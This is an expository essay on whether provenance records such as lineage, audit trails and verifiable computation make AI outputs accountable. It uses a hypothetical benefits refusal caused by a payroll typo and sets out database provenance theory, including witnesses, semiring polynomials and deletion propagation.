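# Does Provenance Tracking Make AI Outputs Accountable?

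## What would it take for a record of origin to make an AI system accountable?

Provenance tracking means recording where data or a document came from and how it reached its present form. Archivists and art dealers have long done this for manuscripts and paintings, and database researchers took it up once data began to travel between organisations. Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009), in *Provenance in Databases*, trace the need to a loss of central control. In their account, people used to trust a database because knowledgeable staff looked after it in one place, whereas on the internet anyone can copy, move and combine data, and nobody in particular vouches for the result.

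AI systems make the problem harder. A language model may build one answer from documents it has just retrieved, patterns it learned in training and results from other programs, and the finished text looks much the same whichever of these it came from. Engineers have responded with citations, logs, watermarks and cryptographic proofs. As *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) points out, Article 12 of the EU's AI Act also requires automatic logging from providers of high-risk systems. People often hope that such measures will let someone trace a harmful output back to its origin and make the right party answer for it. How far a record makes this possible depends on what it tracks and on what accountability requires.

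### A refused claim

A benefits office might use an AI system to decide claims for income support. The system reads the application, looks up the claimant's monthly earnings in a payroll table compiled from employers' reports, compares them with an income limit and writes the decision letter. One claimant earned £900 last month, and the limit is £2,000. Someone at her employer typed an extra zero, so the table lists her earnings as £9,000 and the system refuses her claim.

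The case is invented, but its parts are common in practice. Under Universal Credit, the UK's main working-age benefit, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) generally bases a claimant's earnings on the payroll information it receives from the tax authority, HMRC, during the assessment period. Revenuebenefits' *RTI and Universal Credit* adds that if an employer who reports in real time sends nothing, the DWP generally treats the earnings as nil. In the United States, WSB-TV's *Social Security errors for woman with disability put her in danger* (2026) describes a woman who learned that she supposedly had a six-figure income from a job on the other side of the country and was fighting to keep her health cover. Pradhan, Liss and Wells (2026), in *'I just wanted to give up'*, report on a Michigan woman who qualified for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.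 The state denied her coverage because of an error in its benefits system and took months to reverse the decision. An AI model that reads the same administrative data inherits these problems.

### What each kind of record tracks

The most general definition of provenance is in *PROV-DM* (2013), from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. It defines provenance as a record of everyone and everything involved in producing, influencing or delivering some data or thing. The record is built from entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing, such as the payroll table or the refusal letter. An activity, such as the model's run, is a process that uses or generates entities. An agent bears some form of responsibility for an activity or an entity.

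The standard also distinguishes between using something and deriving something else from it. If a painter mixes a colour that never reaches the canvas, the finished painting does not derive from that paint. Similarly, a list of every table the benefits system opened would be longer than a list of what shaped the letter. W3C does not specify how to determine which items belong on the shorter list.

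Lineage is the chain of sources and transformations behind an output. Cheney and colleagues use the word as another name for provenance. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, use it more narrowly for what happened to the data, while provenance also covers who created the data, under what authority and with what rights attached. In database theory, the lineage of an output row is the set of all input rows that contributed to it. For the refusal, that set would contain the claimant's payroll row and the row that stores the income limit.

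Attribution can connect an output to a source in two different ways. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, call a source corroborative if it supports what the model wrote, as a good citation does, and contributive if it influenced the model to write it. They define both in the same form. A function *v*(*z*, *s*) scores a piece of output *z* paired with a candidate source *s* from a collection *D*, and the method keeps every pair whose score reaches a cutoff *α*. The two kinds differ in what *v* measures and in where the sources may come from. If a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres, an encyclopaedia page that appeared after the model's training can corroborate the figure but cannot have contributed to it. Training data attribution looks for contributive sources in the training set, and context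 attribution looks for them in the text the model received along with the question. W3C uses "attribution" in another sense, to mean ascribing a thing to an agent, as when a reader attributes a blog post to its author.

Verifiable computation lets one party check another's run of a program. Walfish and Blumberg's *Verifying computations without reexecuting them* describes a verifier that sends a program *p* and an input *x* to a prover, which returns an output *y* and evidence that *y* = *p*(*x*). The verifier need not trust the prover, and in the useful cases checking the evidence takes less computation than running the program again. Such evidence provides a derivation guarantee, an assurance that an output follows from stated inputs by a stated process. It does not establish that *x* is true.

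These methods track different objects, and a record that is complete for one of them can be blank for the others.

| Object tracked | Methods | Content in the benefits case |
|---|---|---|
| Source documents | Lineage, citations, context attribution | The payroll row and the income limit that the system looked up |
| Training data | Training data attribution, dataset documentation | The texts and past decisions that shaped how the model reads a claim |
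| The run of the model | Verifiable computation | The program and inputs that yielded the refusal |
| The published file | Watermarks (hidden signals in the content), content credentials (signed metadata about how a file came about) | Evidence that the letter came from the office's system |
| The chain of actions | Audit trails, agent logs | Who approved the system, and what it did after the refusal, such as stopping a payment |

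### What accountability requires

The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens traces it to 1085, when William I made England's property holders give a count of what they owned. Citizens now expect the authorities to account to them instead. Bovens thought the modern term had become a dustbin for good intentions, so he defined accountability narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

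Under this definition, an actor who is free to give whatever account it likes, or none, is not accountable, because it has no duty to explain itself. A press release does not count either, because no particular forum has to examine it. For the same reason, Bovens holds that transparency alone is not enough, although he calls open government a very important prerequisite because it can give forums information. He requires only the possibility of consequences, which may be as informal as bad publicity. He avoids the word "sanction" in the definition partly so that ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but often secure redress, still qualify as forums. Courts, parliaments, auditors, professional bodies and journalists can also be forums.

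Bovens wrote about European public bodies, and his actors are people and organisations. Software cannot owe anybody a justification or face consequences for a bad one. An "accountable AI system" therefore has to mean a system for whose outputs some person or organisation answers to a forum. W3C defines agents more loosely, to include running software such as a grammar checker. A provenance record could thus conform to the standard and list the AI system as the agent behind the refusal, which would give a court nobody to question. The standard also lets a record show that the software acted for a department, which keeps some of the responsibility, but whoever compiles the record has to add that entry.

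Five questions follow from the definition. An explanation of conduct has to begin with facts, and for an AI output these concern its origin and its making. Judgement needs a standard to measure the output against. The relationship needs a named actor and a forum, and the last element is consequences. So, for any output:

1. Where did it come from?
2. Did the claimed process produce it?
3. Was it right?
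4. Who must answer for it, and to whom?
5. What follows?

The political scientist Johan Olsen divided accountability in much the same way. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes his formula: establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility, applying standards to conduct, and having the capacity to sanction it.

### The five questions and the refused claim

Suppose the benefits office keeps the best possible record of a refusal, and every entry is accurate. The record includes the payroll row that the system read, the employer's submission behind that row, the versions of the income rule and the model, and a cryptographic proof that this model produces this letter from these inputs. It then shows where the refusal came from and that nobody swapped the model, skipped the rule or edited the letter.

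The entries all agree, but this does not show that the refusal was right, because they all descend from the same typing error. Darapaneni and colleagues point out that data systems can be perfectly consistent while all holding the same corrupted value. To find the error, someone has to compare the £9,000 with something outside the record, such as a payslip. The record shortens the search, since a claimant who sees it can go straight to the payroll row, but it cannot settle which standard applies. DWP's guidance *Real Time Information* bases earned income on the date and amount that the employer reported as paid. A refusal can follow that kind of rule exactly and still be wrong about what the claimant earned.

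The party who must answer could be the employer whose clerk typed the figure, the payroll software company, the tax authority that passed the figure on, the office that refused the claim, or the supplier of the model. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. A forum can deal with it by holding to account the whole organisation, its head, any of its members, or each individual in proportion to what they did. A good record would list everyone involved, but law, contract and the forum's own practice determine which of them must answer.

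Knowing exactly where an error began can still leave open how to correct it. Staffology Payroll's *Incorrect pension figures reported to HMRC and Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) describes a software bug that, from 3 March to 19 May, overstated pension contributions in the reports on employees who claim Universal Credit. The company found the bug, dated it and fixed it. But neither the company nor the employers could tell which employees claim the benefit, and the company warned that correcting the figures afterwards could cause further problems with people's awards. Its solution was for employees, who had the least part in the error, to raise a dispute with DWP themselves. The company expected the effect on most awards to be small.

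A UK claimant can ask the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) to revise a decision, usually within a month, and can then appeal to a tribunal. According to *You reap what you code* (2023), by the British charity Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), DWP freezes a claimant's online journal when it refuses a claim. The claimant can still read the history but loses the easiest way of acting on it, because they can no longer post a message there and have to telephone, write a letter, or print and post a form. DWP's reason was that a closed claim has no case manager to read new messages. CPAG campaigns on behalf of claimants, some of its interviews date from 2021, and DWP may have changed the design since.

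### Necessary condition or substitute?

Some regard provenance as a condition of responsibility because nobody can explain a decision they cannot reconstruct. Ojewale and colleagues imagine a bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, investigators need to know which version of the model was live, what instructions it ran under and who approved it, but in many organisations that information is scattered across configuration files and email threads. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues that the people a system puts at a disadvantage also need logs to understand why. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) takes up the idea of "decision provenance" from Singh, Cobbe and Norval, who argue that inspecting the model is too narrow because accountability requires a view of data as it crosses organisational boundaries. The refused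 claim supports their argument, since an inspector who examined only the model would find nothing wrong with it. In *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) go further and call explicit provenance the necessary condition for responsible AI agents.

Sceptics worry about how organisations will use these records. The benefits office could answer the claimant's complaint with a log in which every step is verified, and a busy reviewer might look no further. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, recommends logging but insists that automatically generated evidence is only an input to an audit, which needs its own scope, authority, independence and process for putting things right. Ojewale and colleagues concede that the audit trails they propose establish the order of events but leave their causes to interpretation.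 Audit trails also move the burden of accountability from outside watchdogs to the companies that build and deploy the systems, which raises the question of who controls access to the logs.

The two positions are partly compatible, because a record can be indispensable and still serve as an excuse, but they differ on how necessary the record is. A tribunal could overturn the refusal on the strength of a payslip, without learning which row the system had read. A defender of provenance would reply that the payslip corrects only one case, whereas lineage would let the office find every other claimant whose figures came from the same faulty submission. The sceptic would then ask what obliges the office to look. Part of this disagreement is empirical, and Ojewale and colleagues propose field experiments to test whether having an audit trail available changes how anyone behaves.

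## What does database theory say a derivation record proves?

Whether a record of origin changes anyone's conduct depends partly on what the record proves. Database theory gives an exact answer for one kind of computation, the database query. A relational database stores data in tables, and a query builds new rows from the stored ones using a few precisely defined operations. Anyone can inspect each step, which is far harder with a language model, so databases show how much a derivation record proves under favourable conditions.

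Cheney and colleagues use an online travel portal as their running example. One table lists agencies, and the other, named "External tours", lists tours they offer.

| Row | Table | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| t₁ | Agencies | BayTours, based in San Francisco, phone 415-1200 |
| t₂ | Agencies | HarborCruz, based in Santa Cruz, phone 831-3000 |
| t₃ | External tours | BayTours, San Francisco, cable car, $50 |
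| t₄ | External tours | BayTours, Santa Cruz, bus, $100 |
| t₅ | External tours | BayTours, Santa Cruz, boat, $250 |
| t₆ | External tours | BayTours, Monterey, boat, $400 |
| t₇ | External tours | HarborCruz, Monterey, boat, $200 |
| t₈ | External tours | HarborCruz, Carmel, train, $90 |

Suppose a customer asks for the names and phone numbers of agencies that offer external boat tours. The database joins the two tables by pairing each agency with each tour under the same name. It then selects the boat tours and keeps only the name and phone columns, a step called projection. The result has two rows, BayTours with 415-1200 and HarborCruz with 831-3000.

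### Lineage and witnesses

Cui, Widom and Wiener (2000), in *Tracing the lineage of view data in a warehousing environment*, studied how to trace a query's output rows back to their sources, and Cheney and colleagues restate the paper's definition of lineage. For a single operation on several tables, the lineage of an output row consists of a subset of each table. Running the operation on these subsets must yield only that output row. The operation must also still yield something when any one row in a subset is the only row kept from its table. Finally, the subsets must be the largest that satisfy both conditions, so that no contributor is missing. For a longer query, one traces the output back one operation at a time to stored rows.

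The BayTours row has the lineage {t₁, t₅, t₆}, and the HarborCruz row has {t₂, t₇}. Lineage also covers values that no table contains. If a query averages the boat fares for each destination and keeps only averages above $250, it returns the single figure $300. The lineage of that figure is t₆ and t₇, the $400 and $200 trips to Monterey. Since the output does not include Monterey, the tracing algorithm must recover the intermediate row (Monterey, $300) before it can find those trips.

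A lineage does not distinguish rows that the output needed from rows that could have stood in for each other. For example, BayTours would still appear in the first result if it ran only one of its two boat tours. In *Why and Where*, Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2001) separated the source data that influenced an output's existence from the places its contents came from, and defined the first using witnesses. A witness for an output row *o* of a query *Q* is any set of stored rows *J* that is enough to produce it, so that *o* ∈ *Q*(*J*). The whole database is a witness, and so is the lineage. In the travel example, a set is a witness for BayTours exactly when it contains t₁ and at least one of t₅ and t₆. Of the 256 subsets of the eight rows, 96 are witnesses, and most of these contain irrelevant rows. A minimal witness is one that stops being a witness if it loses any row. BayTours has two minimal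 witnesses, {t₁, t₅} and {t₁, t₆}.

Why-provenance is a shorter list of witnesses, computed from the structure of the query. A stored row has only itself as a witness. A join merges each witness from one side with each witness from the other. A union or projection pools the witnesses of rows that become identical. For BayTours, this gives the same two sets as before. Cheney and colleagues prove that every witness contains one from this list, so the list represents all 96. Their proof covers queries built from selection, projection, join, renaming and union. These queries are monotone, so extra data can add results but never remove any.

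Database theory can also measure how much each row matters to an output. Glavic (2021), in *Data Provenance*, describes a strict test that counts a row as a cause only if deleting it removes the output. Row t₁ passes, but t₅ and t₆ fail because the output survives as long as one of them remains. A looser test allows some other rows to be deleted first, provided the output survives. Row t₅ passes this test because, once t₆ is deleted, deleting t₅ removes the output, and t₆ passes for the same reason. Meliou and colleagues used this test to define a score called responsibility, equal to 1/(1 + *k*), where *k* is the smallest number of other rows that must be deleted first. Row t₁ scores 1, and t₅ and t₆ score ½ each. Despite its name, the score measures only how far an output depends on a row and does not identify anyone who must answer for the row.

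Where-provenance tracks the cells from which a query copied a value. HarborCruz's phone number comes from the phone cell of t₂, and its name also comes from t₂ if the query takes names from the agencies table. In that case, no output text comes from t₇, the boat trip, although HarborCruz would not be in the result without that row. Cheney and colleagues prove that every cell in the where-provenance belongs to some row in the lineage, but the lineage often contains rows that supplied no text. Someone who traces the phone number to its cell can find out who typed it, but not why the agency is in the result.

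### Provenance as a polynomial

Why-provenance still omits how the rows combined. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, record this with ordinary algebra, a method known as how-provenance. They tag each stored row with its own symbol. A join multiplies the tags of the rows it combines, and a union or projection adds the tags when it merges identical rows. A selection multiplies a row's tag by 1 if the row passes and by 0 if it fails. Each output row gets a provenance polynomial, in which multiplication means "used together" and addition means "or alternatively". The polynomial for BayTours in the boat query is t₁·t₅ + t₁·t₆.

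Another query from the survey shows what the algebra adds. It asks for every city where an agency offers tours, with the agency's phone number, and assumes that each agency also offers tours in its home city. The polynomial for the output row (San Francisco, 415-1200) takes shape as follows:

1. The query makes a list of agencies and cities by uniting home cities with tour destinations. The pair (BayTours, San Francisco) arises from t₁, the agency's home, and again from t₃, its cable car tour. The tag is t₁ + t₃.
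2. To fetch the phone number, the query joins this list with the agencies table, where BayTours is row t₁. The tag becomes t₁·(t₁ + t₃).
3. The query drops the agency's name. No other row has the same city and phone number, so there is nothing to add. Multiplying out gives t₁² + t₁·t₃.

The row therefore has two derivations. One uses t₁ twice, and the other uses t₁ together with t₃. The different kinds of provenance for this one row look like this:

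| Kind of record | Content for (San Francisco, 415-1200) |
|---|---|
| Provenance polynomial | t₁² + t₁·t₃ |
| Why-provenance | {t₁} and {t₁, t₃} |
| Minimal witnesses | {t₁} |
| Lineage | {t₁, t₃} |
| Where-provenance | City from the home city in t₁ and the destination in t₃; phone number from t₁ |

The polynomial contains the most information about rows. Ignoring its exponents and coefficients gives the why-provenance. Discarding the non-minimal sets in the why-provenance leaves the minimal witnesses, and merging all of its sets gives the lineage. The minimal witnesses aren't enough to recover the lineage, because they don't include t₃. Where-provenance can't be computed from the polynomial, because the polynomial's symbols stand for whole rows, not cells.

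The lost detail matters when someone doubts a source. Green and colleagues give an example of two output rows that have the same lineage, {*r*, *s*}, but different polynomials, 2*r*² + *r*·*s* and 2*s*² + *r*·*s*. If *s* turns out to be unreliable and a reader sets it to 0, the first row still has two derivations from *r* alone and the second has none, a difference the lineage would not have shown.

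The algebra needs rules, because a row's provenance should not depend on accidents such as the order in which the database joins its tables. Green and colleagues list identities that people expect queries to obey, for instance that join distributes over union. They prove that these hold for tagged tables if and only if the tags form a commutative semiring. This is a set with two operations, + and ·, and two special elements, 0 and 1, that satisfy the following laws for all *a*, *b* and *c*:

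| Law in symbols | Law in words | Meaning for provenance |
|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* = *b* + *a* | Addition is commutative | The order of alternatives is irrelevant |
| (*a* + *b*) + *c* = *a* + (*b* + *c*) | Addition is associative | So is their grouping |
| *a* + 0 = *a* | Adding 0 changes nothing | An absent row offers no alternative |
| *a*·*b* = *b*·*a* | Multiplication is commutative | The order of joint use is irrelevant |
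| (*a*·*b*)·*c* = *a*·(*b*·*c*) | Multiplication is associative | So is its grouping |
| *a*·1 = *a* | Multiplying by 1 changes nothing | A row that nobody needs to track has no effect |
| *a*·(*b* + *c*) = *a*·*b* + *a*·*c* | Multiplication distributes over addition | Using *a* with either of two rows amounts to two derivations |
| *a*·0 = 0 | Multiplying by 0 gives 0 | A derivation fails if it needs an absent row |

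School algebra satisfies all of these, but a semiring does not require subtraction. Nor does it require *a* + *a* = *a* or *a*·*a* = *a*. Both laws hold for yes-or-no values, since "yes or yes" is just "yes", but not for databases that count duplicates, where two copies plus two copies make four. Because polynomials don't rely on either law, they work for both kinds of database.

### The zoologists' notes

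Suciu (2026), in *Provenance, Semirings, and K-Relations*, teaches the method with an example borrowed from Val Tannen, one of its inventors. A zoologist has noted that cats eat mice (row *p*) and rats (row *q*). A colleague's notes on colour list the mouse as gray (row *r*) and as red (row *s*), and the rat as gray (row *t*). A third researcher joins the two sets of notes on the prey animal to find out what colour of food each predator eats. There are two results:

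- "cat, gray" has the polynomial *p*·*r* + *q*·*t*, because the cat can get gray food from the mouse or from the rat.
- "cat, red" has the polynomial *p*·*s*.

Suppose a reader trusts everything except the two notes on the mouse's colour. For yes-or-no trust, plus means "or" and times means "and". The result "cat, gray" evaluates to (yes and no) or (yes and yes), which is yes because the second derivation uses the rat instead of the mouse. The result "cat, red" evaluates to (yes and no), which is no.

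Another reader might prefer confidence scores between 0 and 1, and give 0.9 to each feeding note, 0.6 to the gray mouse, 0.1 to the red mouse and 0.8 to the gray rat. Times is now ordinary multiplication, and plus picks the larger number. The score for "cat, gray" is max(0.9·0.6, 0.9·0.8) = max(0.54, 0.72) = 0.72, and the score for "cat, red" is 0.9·0.1 = 0.09. In Tannen (2017), *The Semiring Framework for Database Provenance*, an earlier version of the example uses the same polynomials to work out security clearances and prices:

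| Purpose | Plus means | Times means | Values of *p*, *q*, *r*, *s*, *t* | "cat, gray" | "cat, red" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | or | and | yes, yes, no, no, yes | yes | no |
| Confidence | the larger | multiply | 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| Clearance | the less secret | the more secret | public, public, top secret, top secret, confidential | confidential | top secret |
| Price | the cheaper | add | $10, $10, $6, $1, $8 | $16 | $11 |

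The 0.72 is the score of the best single derivation, not the probability that the result is true. If the scores were independent probabilities, the chance that at least one derivation holds would be 1 − (1 − 0.54)·(1 − 0.72), or about 0.87. This formula works only because the two derivations share no rows. In an example from Cheney and colleagues, an agency's row is correct with probability 0.7, and the rows for its two tours to the same city are correct with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5. Both derivations need the agency's row, so the probability that at least one holds is 0.7·(0.6 + 0.5 − 0.3) = 0.56. Treating the derivations as independent would give 0.62.

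Calculating probabilities correctly requires keeping the whole expression and evaluating it at the end. *ProvSQL* (Sen, Maniu and Senellart, 2025) points out that this is #P-hard in general, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Whoever evaluates a polynomial therefore chooses both the numbers and what it means for two derivations to support the same result.

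### Computing once and evaluating later

The zoologists' polynomials served four purposes without anyone running the query again. Theorem 4.3 of *Provenance Semirings* guarantees that this works for every query built from selection, projection, join, union and renaming:

*q*(*R*) = Evalᵥ(*q*(*R̄*))

Here *q* is the query, and *R* is a table whose rows carry values from some semiring, such as confidence scores. *R̄* is the same table with each row tagged by its own symbol instead. The valuation *v* assigns a value to each symbol, and Evalᵥ substitutes those values into a polynomial and computes the result using the semiring's own plus and times. According to the theorem, running the query on the actual values (the left side) gives the same answer as running it on the symbols and substituting the values afterwards (the right side).

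This holds because these queries only add and multiply the tags, with 0 and 1 standing for failed and passed selections. Evaluating a sum gives the sum of the evaluated parts, and the same is true of products, so the result is the same whether the values are substituted before or after the query runs. Green and colleagues check this on the polynomial 2*r*² + *r*·*s*. If the table contains five copies of row *r* and one of row *s*, the polynomial gives 2·25 + 5·1 = 55, which is the number of copies that the query produces directly.

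Tannen summarizes the benefit as "do it once and use it repeatedly". If the note on the gray rat turns out to be wrong, setting *t* = 0 lowers the confidence in "cat, gray" from 0.72 to 0.54 at once. ProvSQL implements the idea as an extension of the PostgreSQL database system. In tests on databases of several gigabytes, Sen and colleagues found that queries took around two to three times as long with provenance tracking as without it.

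A system can also avoid that overhead by reconstructing provenance only when someone asks for it, but Cheney and colleagues note that this fails if the source data are gone. A benefits office that overwrote its payroll table every month would have to record provenance as it went.

The theorem's right-hand side needs the valuation *v* as well as the polynomial, and neither the query nor the tagged table supplies *v*. "Cat, gray" has the polynomial *p*·*r* + *q*·*t* whether the zoologists observed carefully or made everything up. A derivation record therefore proves a conditional statement: if *p* and *r* hold, or *q* and *t* hold, then this query yields "cat, gray". Any trust in the notes has to come from elsewhere, such as the zoologists' reputation, a second set of observations or a look at the mouse. Similarly, a database version of the refused benefits claim would have the polynomial *e*·*m*,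 where *e* is the payroll row and *m* the income limit, and the polynomial would be the same if the claimant really had earned £9,000.

A polynomial can also help someone work backwards from a bad result. Suppose the cat's owner is sure that it never eats anything red. Then *p*·*s* should be 0, which casts doubt on the notes that cats eat mice and that mice are red, but doesn't show which is wrong. Both notes could even be true if the cat catches only gray mice. The fault would then lie in the query, which assumed that a cat that eats mice eats mice of every colour. The polynomial has no symbol for the query, so no valuation can express doubt about it.

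Even listing the source records that might be responsible for a result gets harder as the database grows. To remove BayTours from the boat query's result, one must delete either t₁ or both t₅ and t₆. Cheney and colleagues report that finding the smallest such deletion is NP-hard for queries that combine joins with projections or unions, which means no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

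Theorem 4.3 does not cover queries in which extra data can remove a result, such as a list of claimants with no recorded earnings. Later work adds an operation called monus to the framework, which for counts is subtraction that stops at zero. Sen, Karmakar and colleagues (2026) use monus in *Provenance of HAVING Queries in Semirings with Monus* to define provenance for queries that filter on totals or averages, like the one for boat fares above $250. They checked their algebra by computer and found mistakes in earlier papers, including a false claim that multiplication distributes over monus for provenance polynomials. They say such errors are easy to make because these basic structures have some counter-intuitive properties.

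### Equivalent queries, different records

Two queries are equivalent if they return the same rows from every possible database, but equivalent queries often have different provenance. The boat query joins agencies to tours by name, so it can take the name in its output from either table. The customer sees the same answer, "HarborCruz", either way, but the where-provenance is the name cell of t₂ if the query takes the name from the agencies table and the name cell of t₇ if it takes the name from the tours table.

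The other kinds of provenance can differ too. Cheney and colleagues demonstrate this on an abstract table of three rows, and the travel portal shows the same pattern. Compare the query "list every external tour" with "list every external tour whose agency offers at least one external tour". The extra condition is pointless, since every tour in the table meets it, but the database carries it out by joining the tours table to itself. For HarborCruz's boat trip to Monterey, the records are as follows:

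| Kind of record | Simple query | Query with the pointless condition |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance polynomial | t₇ | t₇² + t₇·t₈ |
| Why-provenance | {t₇} | {t₇} and {t₇, t₈} |
| Lineage | {t₇} | {t₇, t₈} |
| Minimal witnesses | {t₇} | {t₇} |

Row t₈, the train trip to Carmel, has no bearing on whether the boat trip exists, but the longer query puts the row in the lineage. Only the minimal witnesses stay the same, because whether a set of rows is a witness depends solely on what the query returns when run on that set. Equivalent queries return the same rows from every set, so they have the same witnesses and hence the same minimal ones. Cheney and colleagues also prove that the smallest sets in the why-provenance are exactly these minimal witnesses, so one can find them without searching every subset of the database.

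The choice of query can affect the evaluation even when the data and the answer are identical. If the boat trip has a confidence score of 0.9 and the train trip 0.5, the simple query gives the boat trip a score of 0.9, while the longer one gives it max(0.9·0.9, 0.9·0.5) = 0.81. With yes-or-no trust, the two queries give the same result, because "t₇ and (t₇ or t₈)" has the same truth value as t₇.

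Suciu states the general rule that two queries agree in every commutative semiring if and only if they agree when the database counts duplicates. A programmer can therefore reorder joins without changing any polynomial, but removing a redundant join may change the polynomial and the scores people later calculate from it.

Researchers have tried to make the other records independent of wording too. DBNotes, a system for managing annotations, can combine the where-provenance of all queries equivalent to the one the user wrote. There are infinitely many of these, but a finite selection is enough. The combined record, however, includes cells from which the user's query copied nothing. For the "HarborCruz" in the boat query's result, it would include the name cell of the train trip. *Equivalence-Invariant Algebraic Provenance for Hyperplane Update Queries* (2020) achieves independence for a restricted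 class of commands that change a database, but suggests that extending the method to more expressive commands would probably lose that independence.

But provenance that depends on a query's wording is sometimes more useful. Glavic points out that someone debugging a query needs to know which parts of that particular query produced the wrong result. An engineer investigating the longer tour query should see the pointless join, since it may be what needs fixing. A customer who wants to know which data support the answer would do better with the minimal witnesses.

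Calling a derivation record "the" explanation of an output is therefore misleading. The record can describe exactly how one query produced a row, but an equivalent query would have left a different record. The minimal witnesses are the same for equivalent queries, but there may be several of them. If the portal justified listing BayTours by showing only t₁ and t₅, every detail would be correct, but a rival who proved that t₅ was a mistake would still find BayTours on the list because of t₆. Similarly, if a decision rests on two grounds, each sufficient on its own, and the record shows only one, someone who contests the decision by disproving that ground will not change the outcome.

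## What does a correct derivation leave uncovered when a premise is wrong?

Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. They call it sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The refusal of the benefits claim rests on this argument: anyone who earned more than £2,000 last month is ineligible, this claimant earned £9,000, and so she is ineligible. The argument is valid, which is all that a derivation guarantee covers, but it is unsound because she actually earned £900.

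An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion. For instance, the claimant might still be ineligible because of her savings. Disproving a premise therefore removes a reason to believe an output but doesn't show that the output is false.

How a derivation record can help after an error depends on what went wrong. A row may be false or missing, or a rule may be wrong. Several rows may repeat one person's mistake. Sometimes every premise is true, but the query returns something other than what its reader wants to know.

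### A false row

Provenance helps most when someone already knows which row is false. Setting that row's symbol to 0 in every polynomial shows which outputs have no derivation left. Database researchers call this deletion propagation, and in a 2007 talk Green and colleagues listed it among the needs of ORCHESTRA, their system for sharing data between independent databases. If the zoologist's note that cats eat mice (*p*) is false, "cat, red" loses its only derivation, *p*·*s*, while "cat, gray" still has *q*·*t*.

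This calculation covers only outputs that carry a polynomial. *Inference-Aware & Privacy-Preserving Deletion in Databases* (2026) points out that deleting a value from the stored table is rarely enough, because saved query results, caches, dashboards and totals may retain traces of it. The paper is about privacy, but a false earnings figure spreads through the same channels. It describes end-to-end verification of a deletion as difficult, and proposes machine-checkable certificates that would combine across the parts of a system.

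More often, someone starts with a bad output and wants to find the row behind it. Makhija and Gatterbauer (2024), in *Is Integer Linear Programming All You Need for Deletion Propagation?*, use the term "deletion propagation" for a problem dating from 1982, which is to choose the source rows to delete so that a given output disappears. A good solution deletes few rows or removes few other outputs, and neither criterion considers whether the deleted rows are false. The way to remove BayTours from the boat query's result with the fewest deletions is to delete t₁, the agency's own row, rather than its two boat trips. But if BayTours is still in business and has only sold its boats, t₁ is correct and the two trip rows are false.

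The responsibility score from the previous section has the same limitation. *The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers* (Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues, 2010) demonstrates the score on a film database, with a query for the genres of all films by directors called Burton. Someone who knows Tim Burton's gothic films would expect horror and fantasy, but the results also include "Musical", which has ten rows in its lineage. Four rows share the top score of 1/3: the film *Sweeney Todd*, which is Tim Burton's only musical, and the entries for the directors David, Humphrey and Tim Burton. *Sweeney Todd* scores 1/3 because the "Musical" result depends on it once two other rows, David and Humphrey, are deleted. Humphrey Burton's *Manon Lescaut* scores only 1/5.

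This ranking helps the user see that the query matched three different Burtons, but none of the rows is false. A row scores highly because the output depends on it, whether the row is true or false.

In *Tracing Data Errors with View-Conditioned Causality* (2011), Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues look for false inputs by adding information about which outputs are right and which are wrong. They studied a phone application that guesses from sensor readings whether its owner is driving, walking, indoors, alone or in a meeting. In a simplified version, the guesses about driving and being indoors both depend on whether the phone has a GPS signal. If both guesses are wrong, the GPS reading is the most likely cause. If the driving guess is wrong but the indoor guess is right, the GPS reading must be correct and the error comes from somewhere else.

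For the full test, three people carried phones for three weeks and noted what they were doing and which sensors were unreliable, such as a light sensor inside a bag. The researchers scored each method by its average precision, which equals 1 if the faulty sensors come first in the ranking. Their method scored very close to 1 and beat versions that ignored the correct guesses.

The same reasoning would help with the refused claim. The refusal has the polynomial *e*·*m*, which alone gives no reason to suspect the payroll row *e* more than the income limit *m*. Suppose the office also knows that it rightly refused another claimant, who earned £3,000. The office could reverse the first refusal by changing the limit only if it raised the limit to at least £9,000, but that would wrongly admit the second claimant, so the fault must be in the payroll row.

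But someone has to judge whether the outputs are correct. The phone application can infer this from how people respond to its recommendations. A benefits office hears about a wrong refusal if the claimant complains, but people who are overpaid have less reason to get in touch. Deletion propagation and causal ranking both start after someone has noticed an error.

### A wrong rule

A rule can be wrong even when every row of data is accurate. For example, the benefits office's rule might count reimbursed travel expenses as earnings, so the office would refuse people whose payroll data are correct.

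Datalog is a query language whose programs consist of if-then rules. Bourgaux, Ozaki and Peñaloza (2023) explain in *Semiring Provenance for Lightweight Description Logics* that database researchers generally treat these rules as part of the query and tag only the facts. The polynomial *e*·*m* then has no symbol that someone could set to 0 after discovering that the rule is wrong.

Description logics are languages for combining facts about individuals with general statements, such as "every mouse is a rodent". Bourgaux and colleagues tag both the facts and the general statements. People who work with these logics already look for "justifications", the smallest sets of statements that entail a conclusion. A justification resembles a minimal witness but can contain general statements as well as facts, so someone who gets an absurd conclusion can see which general statements to suspect.

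Datalog users can get a similar effect by adding one tagged fact for each rule and making it a condition of that rule, as Bourgaux and colleagues describe. If *u* is the tag for the benefits rule, the refusal's polynomial becomes *e*·*m*·*u*, and setting *u* = 0 identifies every decision that relied on the rule.

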